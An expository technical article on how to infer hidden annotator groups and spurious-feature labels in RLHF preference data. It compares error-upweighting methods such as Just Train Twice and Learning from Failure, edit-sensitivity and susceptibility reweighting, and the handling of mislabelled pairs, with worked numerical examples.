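# Inferring hidden groups in preference data when annotator and bias labels are missing

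## What is hidden in preference data, and why it matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to align a large language model with what people want. Annotators pick the response they prefer from each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict those picks, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Records of these comparisons often do not show who made a choice, what that person generally cares about, or whether the chosen answer was better or merely longer. This matters because a reward model trained on all the data together tends to fit whatever is common, and some of what is rare deserves protection, such as the preferences of a smaller group of people or the pairs in which the shorter answer was right. Methods for protecting a minority usually rely on labels that identify its members. When those labels are missing,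 researchers have tried to infer them by giving more weight to pairs that a first model gets wrong, by searching for subsets of the data in which a learned rule fails, and by grouping annotators according to how they choose.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the chosen one $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. A reward model $r$ takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference in reward:

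$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The difference $m$ is the margin. At a margin of 0, the model gives each response a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. At a margin of 2, the chosen response gets a probability of about 0.88. If the margin is negative, the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences between rewards.

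Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the recorded choices in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right].$$

A pair with a margin of 2 contributes a loss of about 0.13, and a pair with a margin of −2 contributes about 2.13. The loss is steepest on the pairs that the model gets wrong, but training can't always correct them because the same function has to fit every pair. Suppose nine annotators prefer the detailed answer to a question and a tenth prefers the brief one. Their total loss is lowest when the model gives the detailed answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred, so the tenth annotator's pair keeps its negative margin however long training runs.

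### What training on pooled data recovers

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Suppose annotators fall into groups $u$, with shares $\eta(u)$ of the data and choice probabilities $p_u$. The loss is smallest when the model reproduces the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. If 80% of annotators choose response A with probability 0.9 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1, the target is 0.74, which describes neither group. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, similarly criticizes pooling for fitting an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

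The model reaches this average only when some reward function can express it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training in general finds the closest fit the model allows, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the comparisons in the data. Mixing groups easily produces probabilities that no reward function can match. For example, half the annotators might rate response A four points above both B and C, while the other half rate A and B equally and C four points below them. In the pooled data, A beats B 74% of the time, B beats C 74% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. To match the two 74% rates, a reward function must put A about 1.05 points above B and B about 1.05 points above C. A is then about 2.1 points above C, but matching the 98% rate requires a gap of 4 points.

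Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that, when comparisons cover all pairs of responses evenly, the learned ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This score doesn't account for how much each voter has at stake. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less, which benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant.

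Not all disagreement does this damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if individual departures from the average utility are independent and identically distributed across responses, then under a mild further condition the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The concern is patterned disagreement, such as that in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which response was more helpful, and half which was more harmless. On jailbreak prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both.

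Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated users to study differences between people. They had GPT-4 act as two groups of annotators, one told to prefer responses that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other to prefer responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups in different proportions and measured its test accuracy.

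| Majority to minority | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.452 | 0.724 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.568 |

As the mixture went from 1:1 to 10:1, minority accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.42, worse than guessing, while majority accuracy rose from 0.668 to 0.716. Most of the fall came between 1:1 and 2:1. This makes sense because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, and a modest majority is enough to flip that sign on pairs where the groups disagree.

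The total column averages the other two, giving both groups equal weight. An ordinary test set would contain the groups in the same proportions as the training data. At 10:1, overall accuracy on such a test set would be about 0.69, practically the same as in the even mixture, so a developer who looked only at that number would not notice a problem.

The experiment is artificial because its users follow one-sentence instructions chosen to conflict, and real groups will rarely be so neatly opposed. Even these users cannot have disagreed about everything, since one model could not score near 0.7 for both groups if they had made opposite choices on the same pairs.

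### A label for pairs and a label for people

A minority in preference data can be a minority of pairs or a minority of people, and the missing label differs accordingly.

A bias label describes how a pair relates to a spurious feature, which is a property such as length that predicts the choice in the training data but is not what the reward is supposed to measure. The pair is bias-aligned if following the feature gives the recorded choice, and bias-conflicting if it gives the opposite choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted such pairs in a sample of 2,500 from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several leading open reward models. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so 34.5% of those pairs were bias-conflicting. For technical jargon, the split was 54.4%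 to 45.6%.

Simple heuristics, such as checking for list formatting or counting tokens to measure length, supplied these labels. A bias label therefore takes almost no work to produce once somebody has thought of the feature, but it is missing when nobody knows which feature to look for.

The label also doesn't show whether the feature is spurious. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. Across five features, the size of the exaggeration had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with those of human judges, which suggests over-reliance. For list formatting, however, people mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models departed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

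An annotator type is a hidden category of people who share one reward function, such as the simulated users who all wanted answers suitable for a schoolchild. A person's annotator-type label is the same for every pair they judge, but those pairs can include both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting ones.

A developer would also use the two labels differently. If a reward model has learned to favour length for its own sake, the remedy is to remove that bias for everyone. If some annotators want brief answers and others want thorough ones, there may be nothing to correct, and the developer may prefer to keep both reward functions. But the two situations can produce identical data. When the shorter response in a pair wins, the choice might come from a careful annotator who spotted padding or from someone who always likes short answers, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which.

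### Three data conditions

How much we can infer about hidden groups depends on what the makers of a dataset recorded. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes three datasets that illustrate the main possibilities: HH-RLHF, PRISM, and the paper's own Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data condition | Anonymous pairs | Annotator identifiers | Identifiers and repeated questions |
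| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

When preference pairs are anonymous, an algorithm has only the prompts, the responses and the choices. It can look for pairs where a model predicts the wrong choice, or for subsets in which a feature stops predicting the choice. It cannot combine evidence from several choices by the same person, and there are hard limits on what it can infer about hidden types from anonymous choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that large datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per annotator to estimate each person's preferences separately.

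Identifiers connect the choices that one person made, so they make it possible to group annotators, for instance by fitting a mixture of reward models with the expectation-maximization algorithm. How much they help depends on the number of choices per person. If one type of annotator picks the brief answer 60% of the time and another type picks it 40% of the time, a single choice shifts the odds between the types by a factor of only 1.5. After 19 choices, the median in PRISM, typical odds are about 5 to 1, and after 67, the median in Community Alignment, they exceed 200 to 1. Real choices will separate the types more slowly, because many comparisons don't involve anything the types disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that 60 to 80% of the time, a set of four responses from a language model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security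 first. Annotators who hold the missing values can't show it by choosing from such a set.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) notes that no two annotators in PRISM ever rate the same item, so a difference between two people's choices may reflect the different questions they saw. Asking several people the same question removes that explanation, and asking one person twice measures how noisy that person's choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged identical pairs again after three days and favoured the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but if we set ties aside, this is the rate we would expect if each choice matched a stable preference with probability 0.8. Two people with the same preferences and the same noise would also agree only 68% of the time, so a fair amount of disagreement is compatible with there being only one type.

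Annotator identifiers are not group labels, although the two are easy to confuse. If an identifier links choices 14 and 90 to the same person, we still don't know from this what type of person that is, how many types there are, or whether the population divides into types at all.

Recorded facts about annotators do not settle this either. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha found that the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The pools do differ, but across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Whether the cause is noise or variety among the experts, the label "expert" is a poor proxy for a shared reward function.

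### What the labels are for

Suppose the groups were known. One could then ask for a reward model that does as well as possible on whichever group it serves worst. With $\mathcal{D}_g$ for the pairs that belong to group $g$, the worst-group objective is

$$\min_r \; \max_{g} \; \mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}_g).$$

The corresponding metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which every training example has a group label but the model does not receive group labels at test time.

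*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this objective to preference data. The method trains the language model directly, with the reward implicit in the probabilities the model gives to responses. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws a group in proportion to its size, draws a pair from that group, and raises the group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on the pair. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model, scaling the update by the group's weight. A correction for group size keeps small groups from having less influence merely because the algorithm draws them less often.

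In a test on survey data, the groups were five countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. A country's most popular answer to a question was the chosen response, and another answer picked at random was the rejected one. A version of the method with a squared loss improved the worst-off group's loss and accuracy over ordinary training by shifting weight towards the two countries on which the model initially did worst. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and reduce average performance, and that it helps little when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

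Every step of this procedure uses the group label, including the prompt, where the method adds the group's name or index. Without recorded labels, an inferred group must replace $\mathcal{D}_g$, and the quality of the inference limits the result. If an algorithm split the data at random, each inferred group would contain the majority and the minority in about the same proportions as the pooled data. Each group would then have about the same loss as the pooled data, and the worst-group objective would amount to ordinary training. An algorithm that gathered the annotators' mistakes into one group would do worse, because the objective would put its weight on fitting those mistakes.

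## Upweighting the pairs that an initial reward model gets wrong

An easy way to infer a group is to train a model and collect the examples it gets wrong. A model that relies on a spurious feature will tend to make mistakes on bias-conflicting examples, so nobody has to identify the feature in advance. Most of the evidence for this idea comes from image and text classifiers.

### Just Train Twice

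Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reduced the idea to four steps:

1. Train an initial model in the ordinary way on all the data, but only for a short time $T$.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
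4. Train a final model on the new set.

With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, the final model minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i \; + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary training. The first stage is short because a large network that trains for long enough fits every example, which leaves $E$ empty.

The original tests used four classification datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words predict the answer too often. In CivilComments, mentions of certain demographic groups predict toxicity. The comparison included group DRO, which applies the worst-group objective using a group label on every training example.

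| Worst-group accuracy (2021) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But it lowered average accuracy, which was 1.5 to 7.6 points below the best method's, or 4.2 points on average over the four datasets.

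Newer methods have overtaken Just Train Twice. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods that use group labels only on validation data. Just Train Twice came last on Waterbirds, with 83.8%, and on CelebA, with 81.5%. The best scores were 90.9% and 90.4%, both from the paper's own method, which weights training examples by their similarity to a small reference set with group labels. The gap was smaller on CivilComments, where Just Train Twice scored 69.3% and the best method scored 72.9%. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports a method that consistently beats Just Train Twice without using group labels to choose the model. Not every later comparison is a fresh test, since the text scores for Just Train Twice in *NeuronTune* (2025)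 are identical to those from 2021.

The contents of the error set help explain why the method works. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data but 19.1% of the error set, which included 87.5% of them. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. So the individual examples hardly matter as long as the mix of groups is right. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) similarly found that the success of methods that retrain only a network's final layer closely tracked how much better balanced the groups were in the second stage than in the first.

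### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that trains two models side by side. It starts with an experiment on handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour nearly always predicted the digit. A network trained to recognise digits on this data reached only 50.3% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the spurious feature, the bias barely reduced accuracy (99.97% against 100%). A spurious feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended one.

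The training losses showed the same difference. When the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and fell only later. When the bias was harmless, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

Learning from Failure exploits this gap in timing. On each batch, a biased model $B$ trains with the generalized cross-entropy loss,

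$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one at $p = 0.1$ keeps 32%, so the biased model concentrates on what it already finds easy. A debiased model $D$ trains on the same batch with the ordinary loss, weighted by

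$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}.$$

An example that is hard for the biased model and easier for the debiased one gets a weight near 1. On the coloured digits, with 99.5% of the training data bias-aligned, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 35.3% to 63.4%.

Learning from Failure has no error set and no stopping time to choose for the first stage, but its two models have to be trained together. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues argue that interleaving the updates tends to make training unstable. In their comparison, Learning from Failure did worse than Just Train Twice on all four datasets, by 2.4 to 10.5 points.

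### From images to preference pairs

A reward model doesn't assign classes, so we have to redefine an error. The natural choice is a negative margin. With $m_i$ for the initial model's margin on pair $i$,

$$E = \{\, i : m_i < 0 \,\}.$$

The groups are also different for preference data. Waterbirds has four, one for each combination of bird and background. A preference pair has no class label, because the order in which we write the two responses is arbitrary. Its group depends instead on the sign of the feature difference, the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. For length, a pair is bias-aligned if the difference is positive and bias-conflicting if it is negative.

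Preference pairs have no rare class, so one source of the original gains is missing. The Waterbirds error set also contained many waterbirds on water, apparently because waterbirds of any kind are rare in that dataset, and leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

Suppose we have 1,000 pairs with correct labels. The better response is longer in 800 of them and shorter in 200. The initial model sees only which response is longer, and gives that response a bonus $w$. Its margin is $w$ on the 800 pairs and $-w$ on the 200. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = 0.8$, which gives $w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the model errs on exactly the 200 bias-conflicting pairs. Repeating them changes what length can predict:

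| Factor $\lambda$ | Weight where the longer response wins | Weight where the shorter wins | Best-fitting length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 8 | 800 | 1,600 | −0.69 |

When the pairs that the initial model gets wrong are upweighted by a factor of 4, length does not predict which response is preferred. At a factor of 8, the model learns to prefer short responses, a new bias in the opposite direction.

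Suppose the models also detect quality, through a signal that favours the better response in 75% of pairs, regardless of length. Ordinary training then gives a bonus of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ to the response that the signal favours and 1.39 to the longer one. Because the length bonus is larger, the model always prefers the longer response, so it gets all 800 bias-aligned pairs right and all 200 bias-conflicting pairs wrong. This initial model therefore produces the same error set as one that uses only length. When those errors are upweighted by a factor of 4, the final model drops the length bonus, keeps the quality bonus and is right on 75% of each group. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 75%, while overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

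Learning from Failure applies to preference pairs if we set $p = \sigma(m)$. If the debiased model still has a margin of 0 on every pair, a pair gets a weight of 0.75 when the biased model's margin is −2 and 0.15 when it is 2.

### When the errors miss the minority

The example works because length is the stronger signal. If the quality signal were right in 85% of pairs instead, its bonus would be 1.73, which is larger than the length bonus, and the initial model would be right on 85% of the pairs in each group. It would get 150 pairs wrong, 120 bias-aligned and 30 bias-conflicting, which is the same four-to-one ratio as in the whole dataset.

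Upweighting this error set harms the final model. At a factor of 4, the longer response still wins in 80% of the reweighted data, so the length bonus stays at 1.39. But the repeated pairs are exactly the ones where the quality signal is wrong, so the signal now agrees with the label in only 59% of the data, and its bonus drops to 0.35. Length again decides every disagreement, and worst-group accuracy falls from 85% to 0. The numbers are stylised, but they show that a first stage can fail in a way that leaves the final model worse than no intervention would.

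Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a condition for the first stage to succeed early in training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of bias-aligned examples, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious feature and the intended one. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

then for some time after training begins, the expected margin is negative on every bias-conflicting example and positive on every bias-aligned one. The proof concerns classifiers, in a simplified setting where a very wide network behaves much like a linear model. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.67 times as strong as the intended one.

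Real preference data are less lopsided than the image benchmarks. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in reinforcement learning from human feedback, found that annotators chose the longer response 55.7% of the time in the WebGPT dataset, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. If the condition carries over to pairs, length would have to be about 3.8 times as strong as quality in RLCD and 8.8 times as strong in WebGPT. These required ratios are much higher than on the image benchmarks, but length may well meet them because it is very easy to detect and quality is not.

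There may also be no early phase in which the model learns only the spurious features. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built synthetic data in which they could adjust the complexity of the intended and spurious features. When the features were of a type that a network learns in a series of small steps, it learned the intended and spurious ones at the same time. They show that methods relying on early shortcut learning can fail completely in this case, and they note that the learning curves resemble those on real datasets.

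The opposite danger is training the initial reward model so long that it memorizes its pairs, because it then has a positive margin on all of them, however biased it is. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, point out that large networks reach zero training error on data like Waterbirds but still fail on new minority examples, so they must have memorized the minority examples they trained on. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train the network on one part of the data and retrain the final layer on another. The same precaution suits an error set, which can be built by splitting the pairs in half, training an initial model on each half, and scoring each half with the model trained on the other.

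Timing also differs for reward models, which developers often train for just one epoch, or pass through the data. On Waterbirds, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues got good results with a first stage of 40 to 60 epochs. During a single pass, the margin on a pair just before the model trains on it is a prediction about unseen data, so memorization of that pair can't hide an error. But errors recorded this way come from different versions of the model. The first pairs are scored when the model has learned almost nothing, and the last ones when it may already have learned quality.

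If the model guesses on the first 100 of the 1,000 pairs before it learns to prefer the longer response, it errs on about 50 of those, 40 of them bias-aligned, and on the 180 bias-conflicting pairs among the other 900. If each of these misjudged pairs then appears four times, the longer response still wins in 54% of the data. It is safer to stop training partway through the pass, freeze the model and score only the pairs it has not reached. The remaining pairs can be scored by swapping the halves, and the stopping time becomes a fraction of a pass. Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same half, since a model can apply what it memorized about a response to another pair that contains it.

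### Tuning brings the missing labels back

The stopping time and the upweighting factor still have to be chosen. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both scores are below those of ordinary training, although ordinary training was itself tuned with group labels. Learning from Failure fell even further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

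For example, suppose the quality signal in the 1,000 pairs is right 75% of the time. An upweighting factor of 1 then gives 80% accuracy on ordinary validation data, and a factor of 4 gives 75%. A developer who sees only this accuracy will pick a factor of 1 and leave the bias in place.

The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled examples for tuning, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. But the labels have to describe the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the method's success depends on which subgroups the developer uses to select the model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods in its comparison, including those designed to work without group annotations, also relied on group information for the final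 choice of model.

For preference data, the method makes most sense when the spurious feature is known but laborious to label, such as whether a response flatters the user's mistaken belief. A few hundred careful judgments might then be enough to tune a procedure that runs on a hundred thousand pairs. A developer worried about length, which is trivial to label, can balance the data directly, and a feature that nobody has identified can't be labeled in the validation set used for tuning.

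In the noise-free example we wouldn't need even those, because the right factor is the ratio of correct pairs to errors, 800 to 200. This works only when the errors are exactly the bias-conflicting pairs, which is no longer true if the model makes any other kind of mistake or some of the labels are wrong.

### Evidence from reward models

No published study appears to have trained a reward model with Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure and measured its accuracy on bias-conflicting pairs. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

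*A Long Way to Go* supports the first stage. It tracked the margin on every training pair over several epochs, excluding the first as too noisy, and sorted the pairs by average margin. In the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes, the reward model had relied on length and preferred the wrong response. However, the margins of most pairs stayed close to zero. An error set that includes every negative margin would therefore contain many pairs on which the model had only a weak preference. A stricter cut-off, such as a margin below −1, might isolate the length-driven errors better.

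The same study retrained reward models on subsets of the data:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy, length-balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Length correlation, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, low-confidence pairs only | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
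| Length correlation, length-balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Training on low-confidence pairs alone somewhat reduced the length correlation, which is the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt, but it lowered accuracy everywhere. This method is cruder than upweighting because it discards about half the data.

The length-balanced rows are more informative because balancing uses the true feature, which shows what a perfectly inferred group might achieve. *A Long Way to Go* removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. This eliminated the length correlation on two datasets but barely reduced it on RLCD, so an even split of pairs doesn't guarantee an unbiased model. Some loss of accuracy is expected on test data where length still helps, and some must come from having fewer pairs.

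A less encouraging result comes from direct preference optimization, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, as the method of Ramesh and colleagues does. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the loss on each pair by a power of either $1-p$ or $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Emphasising the pairs that the model got wrong did worse than the standard method, while emphasising those it got right did better, raising the win rate of Llama 3 8B on a length-controlled benchmark from 48.2% to 54.7%.

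This counts against generally giving more weight to the pairs a preference model gets wrong. However, the benchmarks measure average quality rather than group robustness, and Just Train Twice usually lowers average quality slightly anyway. The weights in FocalPO also change throughout training. On Waterbirds, recomputing the error set every 10 epochs instead of every 50 cut the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice from 88.6% to 77.1%, so a fixed error set might have done better here too.

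*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward-model method that is closer to Learning from Failure. One model learns to predict reward from length, and the reward model learns to keep its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The developer has to name the bias in advance, which Learning from Failure tries to avoid.

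### Reducing the weight of suspicious pairs

One can also address the imbalance by giving less weight to pairs that seem to teach the spurious feature. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) scores how biased the chosen response looks and lowers the pair's weight smoothly as the score rises.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead test how the reward model reacts to edits. Simple rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases while keeping its content. If pair $i$ has margin $m_i$ before editing and $m_{i,k}$ after edit $k$, its sensitivity over $K$ edits is

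$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big( |m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[m_{i,k}<0] \Big),$$

and its weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is $\max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i)$. The constant $\mu$ sets an extra penalty when the margin after editing is negative. If a single edit takes the margin from 0.6 to 0.2, the pair's weight is 0.6. Pairs with no valid edit keep a weight of 1.

The penalty applies to any pair whose edited margin is negative, even if the margin was negative before the edit. It therefore reduces the weight of a bias-conflicting pair that the model already gets wrong, whereas Just Train Twice would increase it. Short, plain responses may often avoid the penalty because they leave little to edit, but the formula doesn't exempt them.

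DynaCF still performed well on RM-Bench, a test for reward models that presents each correct and incorrect response in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, which correspond to bias-aligned pairs, and the incorrect response does in Hard comparisons, which correspond to bias-conflicting pairs. With a 4-billion-parameter model, DynaCF raised Hard accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, while Easy accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%.

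Accuracy depended heavily on how often the weights were updated. Computing sensitivities only once gave lower Hard accuracy than ordinary training, at 38.5% when they were computed before training and 40.2% when they were computed after a short warm-up. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a fixed error set worked better than a recomputed one, perhaps because the two signals differ. Sensitivity to edits describes what the current model relies on, so it goes out of date as the model changes. An error set is useful only while the model is still biased, so recomputing it on a partly corrected model loses the information.

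A third approach works backwards from a benchmark. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate each training pair's susceptibility, which measures how the loss on a benchmark would respond if that pair had more weight. They sample many small variations of a trained reward model's parameters and record the loss on each pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If the variations that fit a pair better also do better on Hard comparisons, more weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss. Formally, the susceptibility of benchmark loss $\phi$ to pair $i$ is

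$$\chi_i(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\; \ell_i - L\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. The next step is to specify a target, in this case a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses, where Normal comparisons match the two styles. Linear algebra then gives the smallest change in weights that should move the losses in that direction, and a new reward model trains on the reweighted pairs.

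With a 9-billion-parameter model, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score barely changed. About 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, in effect overruling the annotator.

Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points on safety prompts that deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs' average weight had fallen to 0.27. The longer response had won because it answered the question, so reducing the pairs' weight removed a valid training signal along with the bias. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points without hurting Hard accuracy.

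Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, whereas Just Train Twice requires little more than a second training run. However, the weights can be reused on other models. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller model and 13.6 points on a larger one from the same family, but by only 2.8 points on a model from a different family.

Neither approach discovers an unknown bias. In DynaCF, the developer's choice of edits determines which features count as superficial. Wang and colleagues use RM-Bench's division into Easy and Hard in place of the group labels that Just Train Twice needs for tuning. They also take their headline score from RM-Bench. Their score on the benchmark RewardBench 2, their main outside check, fell by 1.4 points, and they had consulted that benchmark too when choosing the target.

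## Telling minority pairs from mislabelled pairs

Just Train Twice repeats the pairs that an initial model gets wrong, on the assumption that the annotator was right and the model was wrong. Researchers who study noisy labels often assume the reverse about the same pairs, so they discard them or flip them by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Annotators do make mistakes, so neither assumption is unreasonable. But repeating the pairs will amplify any mistakes among them, while discarding or flipping them will erase minority preferences.

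### The 1,000 pairs with some wrong labels

In the same 1,000 pairs, the better response is longer 800 times and shorter 200 times. If annotators record the wrong choice in 10% of each group, the shorter response is the recorded winner in 260 pairs. It really was better in 180 of these, and the other 80 are mislabelled. A model that uses only length contradicts the recorded label in all 260 pairs by the same margin, so its margins can't be used to separate the minority pairs from the mislabelled ones. Its predictions also match the label in 20 other mislabelled pairs, where the annotator picked a longer but worse response.

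Balancing length now requires a weight of 740/260, or about 2.85. Each of the 80 mistakes therefore counts almost three times as much, and the weighted share of wrong labels rises from 10% to about 17%. At 20% noise, half of the 320 pairs the model gets wrong are mislabelled.

| Treatment of the error set | Wrong labels, 10% noise | Wrong labels, 20% noise | Longer response wins, 10% noise | Longer response wins, 20% noise |
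|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 74% | 68% |
| Upweight until length balances | 17% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Discard | 3% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

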